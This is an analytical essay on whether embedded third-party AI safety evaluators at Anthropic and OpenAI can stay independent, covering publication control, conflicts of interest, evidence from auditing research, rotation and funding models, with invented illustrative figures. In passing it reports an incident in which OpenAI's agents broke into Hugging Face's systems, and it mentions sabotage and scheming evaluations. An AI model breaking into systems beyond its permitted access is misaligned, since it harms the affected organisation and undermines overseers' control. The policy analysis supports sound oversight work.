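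The two explanations predict different behaviour only when safety and profit conflict, as they could in Apollo's assessment of OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers may therefore be able to tell how much OpenAI held back.

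Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around March 2027. OpenAI has already filed a confidential prospectus for a share offering, so a damaging report could come out while the company is trying to attract investors. Confirming the findings anyway would be much stronger evidence of a real mission than signing a voluntary accord.

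## Does a long relationship weaken an evaluator's independence?

An evaluator that has tested a developer's models for years knows where problems are likely to be, but it also has more to lose by reporting them. Even honest evaluators may give the benefit of the doubt to engineers they have come to like, or soften a criticism because their organisation needs access to unreleased models.

### Finding a fault and reporting it

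The public learns of a fault only if the evaluator finds it and then reports it, so the overall chance is the probability of finding it multiplied by the probability of reporting it once found. This table uses invented figures to show how the two probabilities might change over time.

| Year of the relationship | Chance of finding a serious fault | Chance of reporting it, once found | Chance that the public learns of it |
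|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Five | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Nine | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

By year five, the evaluator is more reluctant to report faults, but it finds so many more that the public learns more from it than from a newcomer. By year nine, it finds three-quarters of the faults but reports fewer than half of those, so the public would learn more from a newcomer. A modest change in the figures would reverse this. The public would learn more from the year-nine evaluator than from the newcomer if it reported at least 51% of the faults it found, and more than from the year-five evaluator if it reported at least 66%.

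A clean report is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 100 of 200 models have a serious fault, and evaluators never report a fault that isn't there. An evaluator in year five of the relationship reports the fault in 49 of those models and gives the other 151 models a clean report, although 51 of them have a serious fault. A model with a clean report therefore has a 34% chance of a serious fault. In year nine, the chance is 40%.

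If the developer fixes whatever the evaluator finds, published or not, the year-nine evaluator is the most useful of the three. Long relationships may therefore be better suited to tests meant to improve a model than to tests meant to inform outsiders. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire is mostly meant to improve models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

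### Evidence from other kinds of auditing

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on auditors in other fields to see what would make AI audits trustworthy. It reports strong evidence that familiarity makes auditors more lenient. One study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were easier on companies they had inspected before. Another found that credit-rating teams made less accurate judgements when they dealt with clients directly.

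The evidence from financial auditing is more mixed. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found that clients of large accounting firms had worse financial reports in the second and third years of the relationship than in the fourth to eighth, but that reports did not get worse again from the ninth year. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) found that individual partners who had led an Australian company's audit for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. These results are compatible if familiarity affects individual partners more than their firms.

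In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires accounting firms to change the lead partner on a public company's audit regularly, but not to give up the client. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found few benefits from these changes overall. But companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners noticed errors their predecessors had missed or accepted. Rotation also loses some of the knowledge the old auditor had built up.

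Financial auditors and AI evaluators differ in ways that could make these results a poor guide to AI evaluation. A company's accounts follow similar rules each year, while a developer's models and methods change quickly, so an AI evaluator's knowledge may go out of date sooner than an auditor's, even if its friendships with the developer's staff last just as long. The law also requires public companies to hire an auditor, so an auditor that loses a client can expect other companies to need one, whereas an AI evaluator that loses access to a frontier developer has only a few others to turn to.

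#### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories have to hire private auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

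Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much payment, random assignment and repeated measurements each contributed to the improvement. It also did not test whether long relationships made auditors less honest. But it does show that auditors can report much more accurately when clients no longer choose or pay them.

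The result should apply best to AI tests that a second team can repeat, such as a set of cybersecurity challenges. It is a weaker guide to judgements such as whether the risk of sabotage is "very low", because nobody can measure that risk again a week later. The Gujarat factories also had to accept an auditor, while an AI developer can still legally refuse one.

#### Choosing and selling

Raji and colleagues describe similar problems where customers choose their own inspectors. Car owners were much less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their car. In six of the ten third-party audit schemes they surveyed, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and only two of those six require auditor rotation.

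Auditors may also go easy on a client to sell it something else. In one study, financial auditors did worse work for clients willing to buy other services from them later. Testing stations with more to sell to car owners passed more cars that broke emissions rules. But another study found that the chance to sell other services did not affect the quality of independent reports for companies facing a takeover, so the effect may depend on the kind of work.

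### Who controls publication?

Anthropic has set four conditions for outside evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need expertise, including the ability to notice when a test has gone wrong, and financial and operational independence from the developer. They also need enough access to see how the developer trains and safeguards its models, and the freedom to publish what they find. According to Clubic, independence also means that evaluators cannot own a stake in the company.

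Not all of Anthropic's evaluators meet these conditions. SecureBio, in the lowest access tier, needs approval to publish, while METR does not. Anthropic can require METR to make narrow removals, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) discussed all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It judged that publishing them would have disadvantaged Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It also thought Anthropic's stated reason for one removal should have mentioned operational security as well as public safety. Readers therefore don't have to rely on Anthropic's judgement alone, though they still have to trust METR's.

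Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have wanted more control over what evaluators publish than they now have. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

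Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides get to know each other. Under this rule, a long relationship could make an evaluator more likely to report a fault. In the invented example, if Anthropic's approval process lowered a newcomer's chance of reporting from 0.95 to 0.60, the public would learn of only 24% of faults in year one. But a newcomer must satisfy Anthropic to escape this control, so it has a reason to avoid offending the company.

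OpenAI limits which employees its evaluators can speak to, which also affects what they can find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluator's team as well. Raji and colleagues describe a similar problem in monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, which missed several major violations. A study of that monitoring attributed the failure partly to managers who had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Some screening may still be necessary to protect trade secrets.

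The table shows the main limits on publication, along with other dealings that could affect each evaluator's judgement.

| Evaluator and developer | Limits on publication | Other known dealings |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow removals | Free use of models; some METR staff used to work at Anthropic |
| SecureBio and Anthropic | Anthropic must approve | None known |
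| Accenture and Anthropic | The companies had not published final terms by October | Anthropic pays for the work; they also run a joint business group |
| Apollo and OpenAI | OpenAI can remove confidential information and restrict the use of what employees say | Joint research in 2025 |
| Transluce and OpenAI | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | None known |
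| Goodfire and OpenAI | Not clear | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion |

Goodfire turned OpenAI down, according to a report that thezvi cites. That is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to a developer has an unusual reason to impress it. Thezvi also points out that none of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, so the public would not learn this from them even if they were free to publish everything they found.

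### Accenture's two roles

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives their minimum conditions:

- AI developers do not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them.
- Its pay does not depend on its findings.

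Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture the same day. Unless their joint business group is insignificant, Accenture does not meet the second condition.

Research on selling other services gives reason to worry about an evaluator's independence. Accenture helps companies adopt AI, including Anthropic's, so an unfavourable evaluation could hurt its sales. Private companies that rank AI models can have similar conflicts of interest. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) discuss the financial incentives of evaluators such as Scale AI and warn that bias can occur even when an evaluator acts in good faith.

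Accenture's size partly protects its independence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the project over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Anthropic would be far below that threshold, so by this measure Accenture could afford to lose it as a client.

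But Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and the same money could matter much more to Faculty and its managers. A revenue limit that applies only to the parent company would not account for this. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore also recommends strict boundaries between evaluation and other work such as consulting.

Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from a common pool or from governments. The agreement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will evaluate other developers too, which should make it less dependent on Anthropic's approval.

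### What evaluators say about their own conflicts

METR and Redwood Research have described how the wish to keep access affected the report on their investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the confidential information OpenAI removed, the published version left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

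Unlike the evaluator in the invented example, who either reports a fault or doesn't, real evaluators can report a fault in a milder tone or a less prominent place. Readers may then underestimate the problem even though the report mentions it.

The motive METR and Redwood described also has little to do with their income. METR takes no money from developers, and it raised $71 million from donors in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. A well-funded evaluator with a sincere safety mission may still hold back criticism if it believes access for outsiders will prevent more harm than one severe report would.

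*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, also warns that evaluators may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, because developers take part voluntarily and largely control the terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost".

#### Bad news from a returning evaluator

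METR's record with Anthropic is evidence that a long relationship does not prevent public criticism. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected to the sample size and question wording of a survey on how Anthropic's staff used the company's models. It concluded that the cited results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR much more access seven or eight months later, so the criticism did not end the relationship.

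In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR published this shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

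The finding was awkward for Anthropic but may not have hurt it. Investors may like to hear that a company is progressing quickly, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's removals also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

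Published criticism cannot show how often METR finds a problem and doesn't report it. A trusted third party could learn more by hiding known faults in a test system and counting how many each evaluator finds and reports. This would be a fairly good measure of how often evaluators find faults, but a less good measure of how often they report the faults they find, because an evaluator loses little goodwill by reporting a planted fault.

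### Standards for independence

Evaluation organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Its founders included METR, SecureBio, Transluce and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of AI developers and led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Under the forum's first standard, AEF-1, payment must not depend on a test's results, and evaluators should disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

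*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that fixed payment is not enough, because an evaluator may still expect more work or access if its findings are favourable. It recommends further safeguards:

- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they examine.
- People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, should wait before working on the other side.
- Standard contract terms should stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.
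- A public register should list auditors' affiliations and financial interests.

Applying all these rules strictly could exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, since many own shares in a developer or used to work for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor with no such ties. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as the lead auditor knows enough to notice that person's mistakes.

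Evaluators have mostly written these standards themselves, and no official body can yet punish an evaluator that breaks them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", similar to the US board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee financial auditors. The new body could inspect evaluators' work and withdraw their credentials.

### Would rotation help?

Rotation means replacing an evaluator before familiarity does too much harm. To estimate its effect in the invented example, we can assume that the chance of the public learning about a fault changes by the same amount each year between the years listed in the table. The average chance then depends on how often the developer changes evaluators.

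| Change of evaluator | Average chance that the public learns of a fault |
|---|---|
| Every year | 0.38 |
| Every three years | 0.41 |
| Every six years | 0.44 |
| Every nine years | 0.42 |

Changing evaluators every six years is best, but the advantage over every nine is small, and changing every year is worse than either. If real evaluators are at all like this, the mixed results in studies of rotation are not surprising. The six-year schedule would have a larger advantage over keeping the same evaluator permanently, if that evaluator's willingness to report stayed at its year-nine level.

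How a term ends matters as well as its length. A fixed six-year term that cannot be renewed removes the evaluator's reason to please the developer in the hope of renewal. The developer should also be unable to end the term early because it dislikes a finding. But without the prospect of renewal, both sides have less reason to keep informal promises near the end, so the contract would have to spell out the evaluator's guaranteed access in more detail.

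The main objection to rotation is that there are few evaluators to rotate among. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI. It put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. Unless Apollo has grown since then, its six-person team at OpenAI is 30% to 40% of its staff. Evaluators also specialise, so a group that tests for biological risks can't easily take over from one that tests for scheming.

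An evaluator could instead rotate its staff, as accounting firms do. METR could replace two members of its six-person team at Anthropic each year, so that nobody stayed longer than three years and most of the team always knew the company. This should reduce the effect of personal friendships, but METR as an organisation would still have the same interest in keeping its access.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. More fundamentally, the comparison also fails because a bank does not choose its examiners.

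### Changing who pays and who chooses

In a pooled system, developers pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so an evaluator would no longer lose fees by offending one developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start it. But the forum is the developers' association. If its members also decided which evaluators to fund, evaluators would depend on the whole industry instead of one company.

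*Frontier AI Auditing* lists other possible sources of money, including insurers, regulators and companies that use AI for high-stakes work, but does not recommend a particular one. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence on how well any of these sources would work in AI. None of them would change much for METR, which already refuses developers' money and worries about access.

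Having a regulator or an independent board choose the evaluators would address that worry more directly, because a developer could not punish a critical evaluator by inviting someone else next time. Developers would probably object to letting in people they had not checked, so the board could first vet a list of evaluators with each developer and then make the choice itself. For some risks, though, only two or three groups are qualified, which would leave the board little to choose from.

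A less ambitious option is to separate designing tests from running them. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that developers give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on different companies' models and publish the results. Its precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings of cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings help them sell cars. This could work well for standard tests, but not for open-ended investigations such as METR's work on the Hugging Face incident.

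### Two evaluators or guaranteed publication?

Two evaluators can check each other if they examine the same thing. Suppose a developer uses the year-five evaluator and a newcomer at the same time. If they work independently, the chance that both fail to report a fault is 0.51 × 0.62, or about 0.32, so the public learns of it 68% of the time. Each may also become more willing to report a fault, because it would be embarrassed if only the other did.

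The gain is smaller if both evaluators use similar methods or fear the same developer. If the second evaluator reported only faults that the first had also reported, the chance would stay at 49%. OpenAI has four embedded evaluators, but they examine mostly different subjects, so they do little to check each other's work. A second evaluator for every subject would also require many more qualified people. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, but few others may be able to do it for now.

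Guaranteed publication requires no more evaluators. If it raised the year-nine evaluator's chance of reporting a fault from 0.45 to 0.70, the public would learn of 53% of faults, more than in any year of the original example. A useful guarantee would set a deadline for publication, limit removals to categories agreed in advance, and let the evaluator say how the removals affected its conclusions. Someone other than the developer should settle disputes. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests arbitration, which would improve on METR's current right to complain about a removal it cannot reverse.

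METR and Redwood's account of their own drafting shows that an evaluator with a right to publish may not want to use it. The right would work better if developers also guaranteed continued access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator reports. Developers could offer both now, without waiting for a pooled fund or for more evaluators to qualify.
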